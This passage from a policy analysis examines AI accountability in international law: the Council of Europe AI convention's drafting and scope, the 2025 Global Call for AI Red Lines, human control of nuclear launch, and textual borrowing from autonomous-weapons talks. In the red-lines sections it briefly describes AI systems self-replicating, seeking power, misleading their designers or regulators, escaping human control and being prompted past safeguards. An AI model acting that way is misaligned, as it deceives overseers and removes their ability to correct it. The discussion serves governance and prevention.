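A tribunal can do little without records. The Council of Europe calls accountability "inseparable" from transparency and oversight, the subject of Article 8. Its report suggests recording where the data came from, how developers trained and tested the system, and what decisions people made. But the drafters conceded that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it produced a particular output. They also required states to balance disclosure against trade secrets, privacy and national security. The tribunal might therefore learn who set the threshold but not why this woman scored above it.

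Article 14, on remedies, is more concrete. States must ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented. The documentation must go to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected, in enough detail for them to contest a decision. States must also give the mother an effective way to complain to the authorities. These duties would probably help her more than Article 9.

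Article 14's remedies cover fewer cases than Article 9, which applies to all "adverse impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 14 applies only to human rights violations, and only so far as a state's international obligations already require a remedy. The explanatory report narrows the difference somewhat by tying "adverse impacts" mainly to each state's existing human rights commitments. Still, if a court saw the loss of the flat as a hardship but not a violation, someone might be held responsible under Article 9 while the mother received no remedy under Article 14.

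Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. The measures should include documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. If a test had shown that the software flagged too many single parents, the record would prove that the agency knew. Employees could also supply such evidence, but the report presents whistleblower protection only as an option "in some cases".

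None of these articles requires a human to make or confirm a decision. The report only encourages states to provide effective oversight, "including human oversight". A footnote adds that this has an "important link" with human determination and human agency but, unlike UNESCO's paragraph on final human determination, does not reserve any decision for a human.

### What the negotiators dropped

Earlier drafts went further on both liability and human review. The chair of the drafting committee proposed the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in June 2022 and prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in January 2023. The campaign group Global Partners Digital (2023) thought the revised version was a step in the right direction. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working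 Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in July. In December, the Council of Europe (2023) published another draft, with rival wordings in brackets wherever governments still disagreed.

| Draft | What states must ensure | For what harm | Human review of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A "continuous chain" of accountability, responsibility and legal liability | Any unlawful harm | A right |
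| January 2023 | Accountability, responsibility and legal liability | Unlawful harm or damage to human rights and fundamental freedoms | A right |
| July 2023 | Accountability and responsibility | Violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms | No right to it, but the option of dealing with a human "where appropriate" |
| December 2023 | Accountability and responsibility, perhaps only through measures "that seek" to ensure them | Either violations of human rights or adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States recognise the importance of human review or oversight |
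| March 2024 | Accountability and responsibility | Adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Not mentioned |

The term "legal liability" disappeared from the draft convention between January and July 2023. The chair and the secretariat wrote the new wording after governments had gone through the revised draft once, and it was published before the committee had discussed it.

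It is unclear who wanted the change. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan listed the liability clause among 16 provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and hard to put into practice. The Council's own committee on democracy and governance welcomed the language on public-sector liability and wanted it to cover design and procurement as well. Japan's comment does not establish that its objection led to the change.

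The deciding discussions probably took place in private. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that attended the committee's meetings, the United States, supported by Canada and the United Kingdom, proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties. ICC (2023) adds that the committee never formally approved the proposal, although the minutes presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a press report that the Americans wanted to keep countries' positions private.

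The deletion matters because accountability need not involve compensation. A state could claim to satisfy Article 9 by giving the mother access to an ombudsman who can question the agency and publish a damning report but cannot award her money. Under the January 2023 draft, the state would also have had to ensure that someone was legally liable, at least if the harm was unlawful. The explanatory report mentions civil and criminal liability only among the measures a state may use.

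The final article does, however, cover more kinds of harm. Article 9 covers software that floods an election campaign with fake news reports, which may damage democracy without violating any one voter's rights. Suing for damages would be a poor remedy there, because there may be no identifiable victim. This was probably not why the drafters dropped liability, because when "legal liability" disappeared in July 2023, the clause still concerned only violations of human rights and fundamental freedoms, and the reference to democracy came later.

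The negotiators also rejected a proposal that would have weakened Article 9. The December draft included the bracketed words "that seek", which would have let a state comply by trying to ensure accountability, even if it failed. The final article omits those words and requires states to "ensure" accountability, though the words remain in Article 5, on protecting democratic institutions.

Later versions also had less detail about the companies and agencies that might answer for harm. The January 2023 draft defined an AI "provider", who develops a system; an AI "user", who uses it under their own name or authority; and an AI "subject", whose rights it affects. One article set out obligations for providers and users. The July draft dropped both the definitions and that article, and the final text defines only "artificial intelligence system".

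### What the treaty does not cover

The treaty does not cover matters relating to national defence. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which leaves defence out of the organisation's work. Article 9 therefore does not apply to autonomous weapons or to an army's route-planning software.

States also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests. Such activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions, but Article 9 would not require anyone to answer for them. The exemption covers only activities related to national security, so an intelligence service's use of the welfare software to choose people for surveillance could be exempt, but using it against benefit fraud would not be. According to the Council of Europe's report, the treaty also covers ordinary police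 work as long as national security is not at stake. Research on systems that nobody can yet use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The rules for companies depend on whom they work for. A contractor that runs the fraud software for the agency acts on behalf of a public authority, so the state must apply the whole treaty to it. If a private landlord's screening software wrongly rejects the mother when she applies for a new flat, the state has more freedom. It must "address" such risks but can choose how. It may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", which according to the explanatory report can be administrative or even voluntary. An industry code of conduct might therefore be enough.

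Each party must declare which method it will use. The page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed three such declarations in October 2026. Norway and the EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not specify any, so a Ukrainian landlord's duties are harder to predict than a Norwegian one's.

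The treaty also creates no court. The parties will meet in a conference, where they can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that, and must have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance. In a member state of the Council of Europe, the mother could still take her case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts, but she would have to rely on the older European Convention on Human Rights, not Article 9.

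### Is the duty too vague?

The complaint about vagueness dates from the first draft, which was stricter on liability than the final treaty. In September 2022, Türkiye told the committee that the draft treated its subject in very general terms and that a legally binding text needed more detail. It wanted to restore details that an earlier expert committee had worked out in long debates among member states, especially those on levels of risk and on bans.

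Commenting on the July 2023 draft on behalf of business, ICC (2023) asked the drafters to identify the different actors in the supply chain and set out what each was responsible for. It proposed matching responsibility to the ability to manage a risk. Developers would concentrate on risks from design and testing, while those who deploy a system would handle risks that arise from its setting. It worried that small firms, which often build on models they did not train, would otherwise face duties they could not meet. Companies have an interest in narrowing their own responsibilities, but clear rules also help victims, because a supplier and an agency that blame each other can delay a claim for years.

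The Council of Europe replies in the explanatory report that the drafters deliberately wrote the principles "at a high level of generality" so that states could apply them flexibly as circumstances changed. It also cites the variety of legal systems and uses for AI. Some governments had asked for this flexibility. Switzerland, for example, wanted states to have as much leeway as possible in designing their national mechanisms.

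This is a good reply where the technology changes quickly, since a detailed rule about testing neural networks written in 2024 might already be out of date. It is less convincing on how to divide responsibility between suppliers and users, which legislators have long had to settle for medicines, cars and other products. The drafters could have required each state to adopt a rule on this division without dictating its content. The words "adopt or maintain" add to the problem, because a government can claim that its existing law is sufficient, and the treaty creates no court that could reject that claim.

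The duty in Article 9 is vague, but unlike principle (b), it sets a test that a state can fail. A state would plainly violate it by giving public agencies complete immunity for decisions made with AI and offering people no other way to hold anyone to account. It would also violate the article if nobody could trace automated decisions to the people or bodies behind them.

The treaty's general principles may also influence judges indirectly. The legal paper *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that these principles, including accountability, can guide the development of human rights standards. The European Court of Human Rights might then cite Article 9 when deciding what an older right requires of a state that uses AI. That would give Article 9 some practical effect, though the court would be free to ignore it.

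### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, when ten parties signed, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. By 23 October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: fifteen members of the Council of Europe, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU member state had signed separately.

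Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament gave its consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified it at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a Council member, so at least three Council members and one other signatory still have to ratify. Even if all four had ratified the day after the October count, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

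As of December 2026, Article 9 does not yet bind anyone, and no party has to report on what it has done. The EU's declaration on private companies is the clearest evidence of what a party intends to do. For these companies, the EU relies mainly on a law it already had, the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 before signing the treaty. The Act sets rules for companies that sell or use AI, while compensation for victims depends mostly on other European and national laws. The declaration mentions other EU law only as something that "may also apply".

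## From responsibility to prohibition: the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's treaty requires states to ensure that someone answers for harm AI has done. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to prevent some of that harm through an international agreement, reached by the end of 2026, that prohibits certain uses and behaviours of AI. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Call at a UN meeting in New York on 22 September 2025.

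The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the policy group The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley organised the call (launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). No government negotiated it. More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed at first, and by July 2026 the totals had passed 300 and 90. The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals, but their companies did not sign. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

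### The appeal and its list of answers

The appeal is under 200 words long and has no clause saying that responsibility cannot pass to machines. Its closest wording is a request that red lines ensure "all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds". This covers companies, which the REAIM summit's "States and individuals" had left out, but not armies, police forces and anyone else who uses AI without selling it. "Accountable" is also an odd word here, since a threshold cannot question anyone or impose consequences. The signatories presumably meant that companies should have to stay within common limits. They ask for "robust enforcement mechanisms" in the next sentence, but do not say who should judge a company that breaks the limits.

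The signatories' main concern is that humans will find it increasingly hard to exert "meaningful human control" over AI. The organisers avoided the word "extinction" because they thought it would put off most heads of state. They chose loss of control instead, as a more concrete worry that could lead to extinction. In the weapons talks, governments could agree on responsibility but not on control.

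In a separate Q&A on the campaign's website, the organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". They give examples of both, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, since scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. They also warn that the answers may not reflect every signatory's views. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocked the campaign's lack of specific demands. Leaving the bans open probably helped to attract signatures, but it means the Call cannot be cited as proof that a former president supports a particular ban.

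One example, as worded in the July 2026 version of the answers, would prohibit weapons that kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". CoinGeek, a news site that summarised the list in the week of the launch, gave the wording as "meaningful human control and accountability", which is probably an abbreviation rather than an earlier text.

Other differences between the two versions look real. The 2026 list includes bans on AI that endangers children and on manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts. Neither ban appears in CoinGeek's summary or in another early one, *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*. The organisers also expanded their example on cyberattacks from one sentence to a list of cases. They added the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons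 to their historical precedents, and pointed out that coalitions of smaller states had achieved binding bans even when the largest military powers refused to join. The new precedents may mean that the organisers had come to expect less from the US and Chinese governments.

Several of the examples about behaviour resemble five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these.

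The scientists' rules are worded as limits on the machine, but developers would have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. The scientists also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and to open their markets only to countries whose rules met the common standard. The statement contains no clause barring the transfer of responsibility to machines, but it does not treat the machine as the responsible party.

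### Answering for a decision and being barred from delegating it

A non-transfer clause establishes who is responsible after someone has handed a decision to a machine, whereas a red line can forbid handing it over. UNESCO's member states had moved towards such a ban for life-and-death decisions but left room for exceptions. The Call's organisers want prohibitions without exceptions.

A false alarm on 26 September 1983 shows what difference this makes. A Soviet satellite system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and told his superiors so. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. Suppose the Soviet leaders had replaced Petrov and everyone above him with software that could order a retaliatory strike.

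A non-transfer clause would allow leaders to delegate nuclear launch to software. They would remain responsible for any strike and could not blame the software, but by then the missiles would be in the air, and there might be no court left to try anyone. Under a red line against delegating nuclear launch, they would break the rule on the day they switched the system on, even if it then ran for twenty years without a mistake.

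A red line can also make it easier to blame someone. Bonnie Docherty describes a hard case in which a weapon is used properly but does something nobody foresaw. If a rule forbids leaving that decision to the weapon, the commander has done wrong by doing so, and a prosecutor need not show that the commander could have predicted the result. But this works only for harm caused by prohibited uses. If the commander uses a permitted weapon and it kills the wrong people, the prosecutor must again show that the commander could have predicted it.

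The Call's example on weapons combines the two approaches. Suppose an army installs a gun that fires by itself at anyone who climbs a border fence, and names in writing the colonel who will answer for it. This is compatible with principle (b), but it would cross the red line because no human controls the shooting. If a soldier instead fires the gun by remote control, but the army deletes all records of who was on duty, there is human control but no clear accountability, so on the most natural reading the army would cross the line again. Accountability thus becomes a condition for using the weapon at all, which is similar to what Bo and colleagues at SIPRI had concluded earlier.

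A government that wanted to keep its gun could argue that the ban applies only when both control and accountability are missing. Treaty drafters could prevent this by writing "or" instead of "and".

### Nuclear launch

Governments have come closest to a red line on nuclear weapons, but they have changed its wording several times:

| Date | Text or statement | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
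| February 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | Human control and involvement | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration, relaunched | Nothing specific to nuclear weapons | – |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint, paragraph 5 | Human control and involvement | The same actions as in February 2023 |
| November 2024 | Joint position of Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
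| September 2025 | Example in the Call's answers | No delegation to AI | Launch authority and critical command-and-control decisions |
| November 2026 | American account of the Trump–Xi talks | Human involvement, and no autonomous AI in major actions | Military decisions in general |

The Blueprint's drafters revived the nuclear sentence that American officials had dropped from the Political Declaration. They added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, presumably to meet the complaint that the sentence legitimised such weapons. *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, quoted the new paragraph and noted that China had not signed.

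On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This committed China to the basic idea politically, but not by treaty.

The Lima statement is narrower than the Blueprint because it does not mention actions that *inform* a decision. Petrov, for example, had no authority to launch anything, and his job was to tell his superiors whether a warning was real. The Blueprint calls for human control over work like his, but the Lima wording would let a government give that work to software as long as a human leader made the final choice.

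The Call's organisers describe their nuclear example as a principle that the United States and China have already agreed on. That is fair for launch authority, but the example also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which Biden and Xi did not mention.

The organisers also replaced a duty to keep human control with a ban on delegation, and a government can obey the ban while neglecting the duty. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, a presentation to the Pugwash movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, asked what being "in the loop" means if an American president gets information only from screens driven by GPT. Such a president would have delegated nothing, but if the screens falsely showed an attack, the software's output would have largely determined the president's decision.

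The short time available makes this worse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, a decision to use nuclear weapons is supposed to come at the end of a long process that relies on many connected systems. If a country plans to launch before incoming missiles land, its leader may have only minutes to decide. She could hardly check the warning herself in that time, so her control depends on work that people and machines have already done.

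A group of experts tried to address this in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Under these principles, AI systems must not "initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause" the use of nuclear weapons. Humans must be able to review and override their outputs, even under severe time pressure, and both civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and the logic. The words "otherwise cause" would cover the case of the president with the misleading screens, but they may cover too much, since almost any system that contributes to a warning could be one cause of a launch.

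Even a perfect ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would leave other dangers. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) write in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that armies might use AI in conventional weapons that could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. If AI helps one country track another's missile launchers and submarines, the second country's leaders may fear losing them and strike first, even with humans making every decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* also describes the risk of such a first strike.

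The latest wording covers much more than nuclear weapons but requires less. At a summit in September 2026, Xi used the phrase "always under human control" for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. After Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen that November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

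A nuclear strike is certainly a major military action, but Bessent did not define "major", so an army might argue that a single drone strike falls below the limit. He also spoke of decisions that the AI "makes", with humans taking part, and a human can take part in a decision without controlling it. Neither government put the agreement into a written statement after the talks, and according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither has explained how it would work.

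### The case for prohibitions

Supporters of red lines argue that holding people responsible afterwards is not enough when the harm is permanent. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, accepts that liability, fines and criminal penalties can deal with some harms. But it argues that they cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. A company cannot pay damages to a society that no longer functions, and the threat of a later lawsuit may not change the plans of executives who think such a disaster is unlikely.

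This argument is strong for the worst cases but weaker for others on the Call's list, such as chatbots that pretend to be human. If someone loses savings to such a chatbot, a court can order its operator to compensate them, and that prospect would probably make the operator more careful.

A ban also lets others object before anything goes wrong. A minister who sees a plan to let software launch missiles can point to the ban, whereas a non-transfer clause only establishes who will be responsible later. Suppliers can act on a ban too. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The company had set these limits itself and could have abandoned them. Principle (b) would have given it no reason to refuse, since an army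 can promise to remain responsible for whatever it does with the software.

Red lines would also make developers prove that a system is safe before they release it. The article on the OECD's site compares this to nuclear power, where operators must show that a serious failure is extraordinarily unlikely before they start a reactor. *AI Red Lines*, CeSIA's research agenda from November 2025, suggests that the standard for risks to humanity's survival be at least as strict as the one in aviation, where regulators allow a catastrophic system failure about once in a billion flight hours.

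### The difficulty of drawing the line

People must be able to recognise when a red line has been crossed. Self-replication is one of the easier cases, because engineers can observe whether a system has copied itself to another machine. "Power-seeking" is much harder. The article on the OECD's site gives the example of an AI system that requests more computing time for a harmless task a user gave it, and questions whether this unduly increases the system's power. It suggests describing conduct that is definitely acceptable and conduct that is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Regulators could do this, though companies would have a strong incentive to work inside the grey area until the regulators finished.

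CeSIA's agenda shows that OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds for when AI dangerously accelerates AI research. OpenAI's definition included a model that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold was two years' worth of average growth in effective computing power within a single year, or roughly a thousandfold increase. Because one company measured time and the other computing power, a model could cross one threshold and not the other. CeSIA complained that vague company thresholds are easy to reinterpret when the next model arrives.

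Drawing a line too early also has drawbacks. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. CeSIA now thinks a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, and it concedes that some red lines could do more harm than good. The World Economic Forum (2025) listed possible red lines on behaviour but stressed that it was not recommending all of them for regulation.

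Compliance is also hard to prove. According to the article on the OECD's site, developers of large language models probably cannot show that their systems will never cross a given line. Engineers cannot fully trace why such a model produces a particular output, and users keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. The article concludes that developers who cannot show this should redesign their systems. If governments applied that rule strictly, they might have to take most current chatbots off the market, which few would do. If they accepted weaker evidence, a red line would be more like an ordinary safety standard, with some tolerated risk of failure.

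The rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons has the opposite problem. It is fairly clear, but no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors examine its command systems. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The Call's organisers therefore want an independent body to verify compliance. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Software is harder to verify than chemical stockpiles because a military can change the code after inspectors leave.

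A ban also does not settle who pays when someone breaks it. Suppose a company releases an AI agent that copies itself across the computers of forty hospitals and destroys patient records. The company has crossed the red line on self-replication. The Call's answers propose national regulators that license advanced systems, conduct safety audits and impose "severe penalties". A fine would normally go to the state, however, and neither the Call nor its answers include a liability rule to determine whether the patients can claim from the developer, the hospital that installed the agent, or the user whose prompt set it off.

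The organisers later addressed part of this in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which CeSIA and The Future Society published with that group on 24 September 2026. They asked governments to "clarify liability" and to give an independent authority the power to enforce regulation, but did not propose how to divide liability between developers and users. Their main demand was for limits on recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) until developers can do it safely.

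### How governments responded

The organisers had sketched a timetable in which governments could endorse the first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define more at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. By the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

By its own account, the campaign engaged with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records that one took place around a London conference in December 2025 that drew more than 140 people. The organisers were encouraged that the same six areas of risk, including autonomous weapons and loss of control, came up at every workshop. But people who attend a workshop on red lines probably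 agree with one another more than their governments do.

Senior officials took up the idea in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines at the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Call's organisers, who soon put the number of leaders at more than 27, welcomed this and urged governments to open negotiations "now" on common thresholds and an authority to verify them. Regulators would need mandatory testing to enforce a prohibition, but testing is not itself a prohibition. They would also have to decide which results should keep a model off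 the market.

The Call was for governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. On 24 November, the head of the UN was still urging countries to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

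## Did the wording come from the weapons talks? The evidence for borrowing

The wording of the five later texts may come from principle (b), or their drafters may have reached the same idea independently. If several groups decided independently that machines cannot answer for harm, the idea probably has wide support. Copying would be weaker evidence of support, because it would mostly reflect diplomats' preference for reusing wording that has already been accepted in a negotiation.

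### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on the question:

- A shared string of words is hard to explain by chance if it is long. It cannot show who copied whom, or whether both copied a third text, and it misses anyone who borrowed an idea and reworded it.
- An explicit citation proves that the drafters knew of a source, though not that they took a particular sentence from it. A missing citation proves little, because committees often delete references.
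- Shared people or institutions show that the drafters had an opportunity to borrow. But someone who attends two negotiations may have held the idea before either began.
- An earlier common source weakens the case, since both groups could have drawn on it. Nobody can prove that no such source exists, so this test can refute a claim of borrowing more easily than confirm one.

The weapons talks themselves contain a clear case of copying. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS shares 17 consecutive words with principle (b), from "accountability cannot be transferred" to "life cycle of the", ignoring the full stop in the middle. None of the five later texts shares nearly as long a run of words with the principle.

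Even people who know a phrase well may change it when they repeat it. In a United Nations transcript from the weapons talks, a delegate supports the provision on a responsible chain of "human control and command", where the official wording is "human command and control". The delegate was plainly referring to the text under discussion, but a search for identical wording would match only part of the phrase.

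### The wordings side by side

| Text | Key phrase | Bearer | Object | Exclusion | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle (b), 2018–19 | "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" | Humans | Decisions on the use of weapons | Transfer of accountability to machines | Responsibility "must be retained" |
| UNESCO, paragraph 36, 2021 | "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" | Humans | Decisions and actions that rely on AI | Replacement of ultimate human responsibility | Statement of impossibility |
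| Political Declaration, 2023 | "within a responsible human chain of command and control" | Nobody named | Military use of AI | None | Use "needs to be accountable" |
| REAIM Blueprint, paragraph 9(c), 2024 | "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines" | Humans | Use and effects of military AI | Transfer of responsibility and accountability to machines | Stakeholders "acknowledge" it |
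| Council of Europe treaty, Article 9, 2024 | "accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts" | Nobody named | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | None | Binding duty on states, once in force |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, example on weapons | "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability" | Humans | Weapons used to kill people | Use of such weapons without control and accountability | Suggested prohibition |

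### Counting the words

The Blueprint comes closest to principle (b). They share four consecutive words, "be transferred to machines", and the match would be longer if the Blueprint used "cannot", as principle (b) does, instead of "can never".

UNESCO's paragraph 36 shares only the phrase "human responsibility" with principle (b). It has more in common with the Blueprint, since both contain "responsibility and accountability" and "can never". Five of the nine words in the relevant half of the Blueprint's sentence are in UNESCO's paragraph and the other four are in principle (b), so a drafter with both texts could have assembled it without adding anything.

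However, the drafters may not have needed UNESCO. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) already pairs accountability with responsibility in two places, and "can never" is an emphatic "cannot". The first half of the Blueprint's sentence has an obvious source within REAIM, since its opening words, "humans remain responsible and accountable for", are also in the 2023 Call to Action, which the drafters said they were building on.

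The same short strings of words also appear where nobody borrowed anything. UNESCO's paragraph 42 shares the four words "life cycle of the" with principle (b), but engineers use that expression for any product. In 2019 a UN panel wanted humans "to be accountable for their use", where "their" refers to AI systems. The Blueprint also makes humans "accountable for their use" of AI, but there the word refers to the humans.

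The best verbal evidence of borrowing in the Blueprint is the word "machines", which appears only in paragraph 9(c). Elsewhere the Blueprint uses "AI applications", "AI capabilities" and "systems enabled by AI", which suggests that the phrase in 9(c) came from another source. Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's Recommendation offers no similar evidence, because it uses "AI system", as the rest of the Recommendation does.

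The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and principle (d) has "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The nine words are the same, but "human" is in a different place. In both texts the phrase follows "including through" and explains how to achieve accountability. A count of matching strings would almost miss this, because the longest match between the Declaration's sentence on accountability and principle (d) is three words. The match is much better than the one between the Blueprint and principle (b), although it scores lower on that count.

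Article 9 of the Council of Europe's treaty shares the phrase "responsibility for" with principle (b), which gives it the same score as UNESCO's paragraph 36. This match is weak evidence of borrowing, because an article about responsibility would probably use those two words anyway.

### What the drafters cited

Paragraph 19 of the REAIM Blueprint lists the expert group on autonomous weapons among related initiatives and calls for these initiatives to complement one another. The Blueprint also mentions the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. It does not attribute paragraph 9(c) to the expert group, but its drafters obviously knew of the group's work.

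The preamble to UNESCO's adopted Recommendation does not mention the CCW, but this is only weak evidence against borrowing, because governments had removed many references during the negotiations and replaced them with a general mention of existing frameworks. The experts' draft of September 2020 is stronger evidence. In it, the UNESCO group listed work by the OECD, the G20, the European Commission, the Council of Europe, the African Union and the Arab League, along with seven initiatives by companies, professional bodies and campaigners. They also included "weaponization" among the ethical issues, but did not cite the principles on autonomous weapons. Since they acknowledged so many other sources, they would probably have acknowledged these principles if they had been working from them.

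In their explanatory report, the Council of Europe's negotiators acknowledged at least one borrowing, the OECD's definition of an AI system. The treaty's preamble refers to human rights instruments and not to the CCW, which is unsurprising because the treaty excludes national defence.

The treaty's explanatory report shares one unusual word with the weapons talks, but this is weak evidence of borrowing. Under another of the guiding principles, governments should not "anthropomorphize" autonomous weapons when they make policy, and the explanatory report warns against anthropomorphising AI in ways that interfere with human dignity. Writers on AI ethics use the word constantly, and the two warnings have different purposes.

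The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite both UNESCO and the Council of Europe. They list several arms treaties as historical precedents, but not the CCW. Yet its protocol on blinding lasers would have suited their argument, because states banned those weapons before any army had used them widely.

### People who attended both sets of talks

Amandeep Singh Gill is the clearest personal link between the weapons talks and general AI policy. He chaired the expert group when it agreed on principle (b) in late August 2018. He was also one of two executive directors of the secretariat for the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had convened that July.

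The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published *The Age of Digital Interdependence* in June 2019. In recommendation 3C, which Digital Watch reproduces in *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, the panel wrote that designers should build autonomous systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and hold humans accountable for their use. It also wrote that "life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines".

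The second part closely resembles the last sentence of UNESCO's paragraph 36. The first seven words of the panel's sentence also appear there, but UNESCO's sentence ends with "ceded to AI systems" and the panel's with "delegated to machines". UNESCO's experts knew the panel's report, because they cited it in September 2020. One of them, the Brazilian roboticist Edson Prestes, had also been a member of the panel.

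But this seven-word match is weaker evidence than most, because "life and death decisions" is a stock expression and "should not be" is common in documents of this kind. The timing also weakens the case for borrowing. The experts cited the panel but did not include the sentence, which governments added in 2021. A delegate may have taken it from the panel's report, or may have wanted to strengthen the experts' own line about final human determination in life and death decisions.

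Even if UNESCO borrowed the sentence, it did not take it from principle (b). The states in the weapons talks had agreed that humans stay responsible, but not that humans must make every decision to kill. The panel's sentence was closer to the personal view of Guterres, who told the expert group in March 2019 that machines with the power to take lives without human involvement were "morally repugnant" and that states should prohibit them. In the same message, as Scoop (2019) reported, he quoted the first sentence of principle (b) and called the group's 2018 statement an "important line in the sand".

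Guterres's praise shows that the UN's leadership knew of the clause within seven months, but not that UNESCO's 24 experts, who were working independently, had read it. Gill's appointment as the UN's technology envoy does not show a link either, because it came in 2022, after UNESCO had adopted its text.

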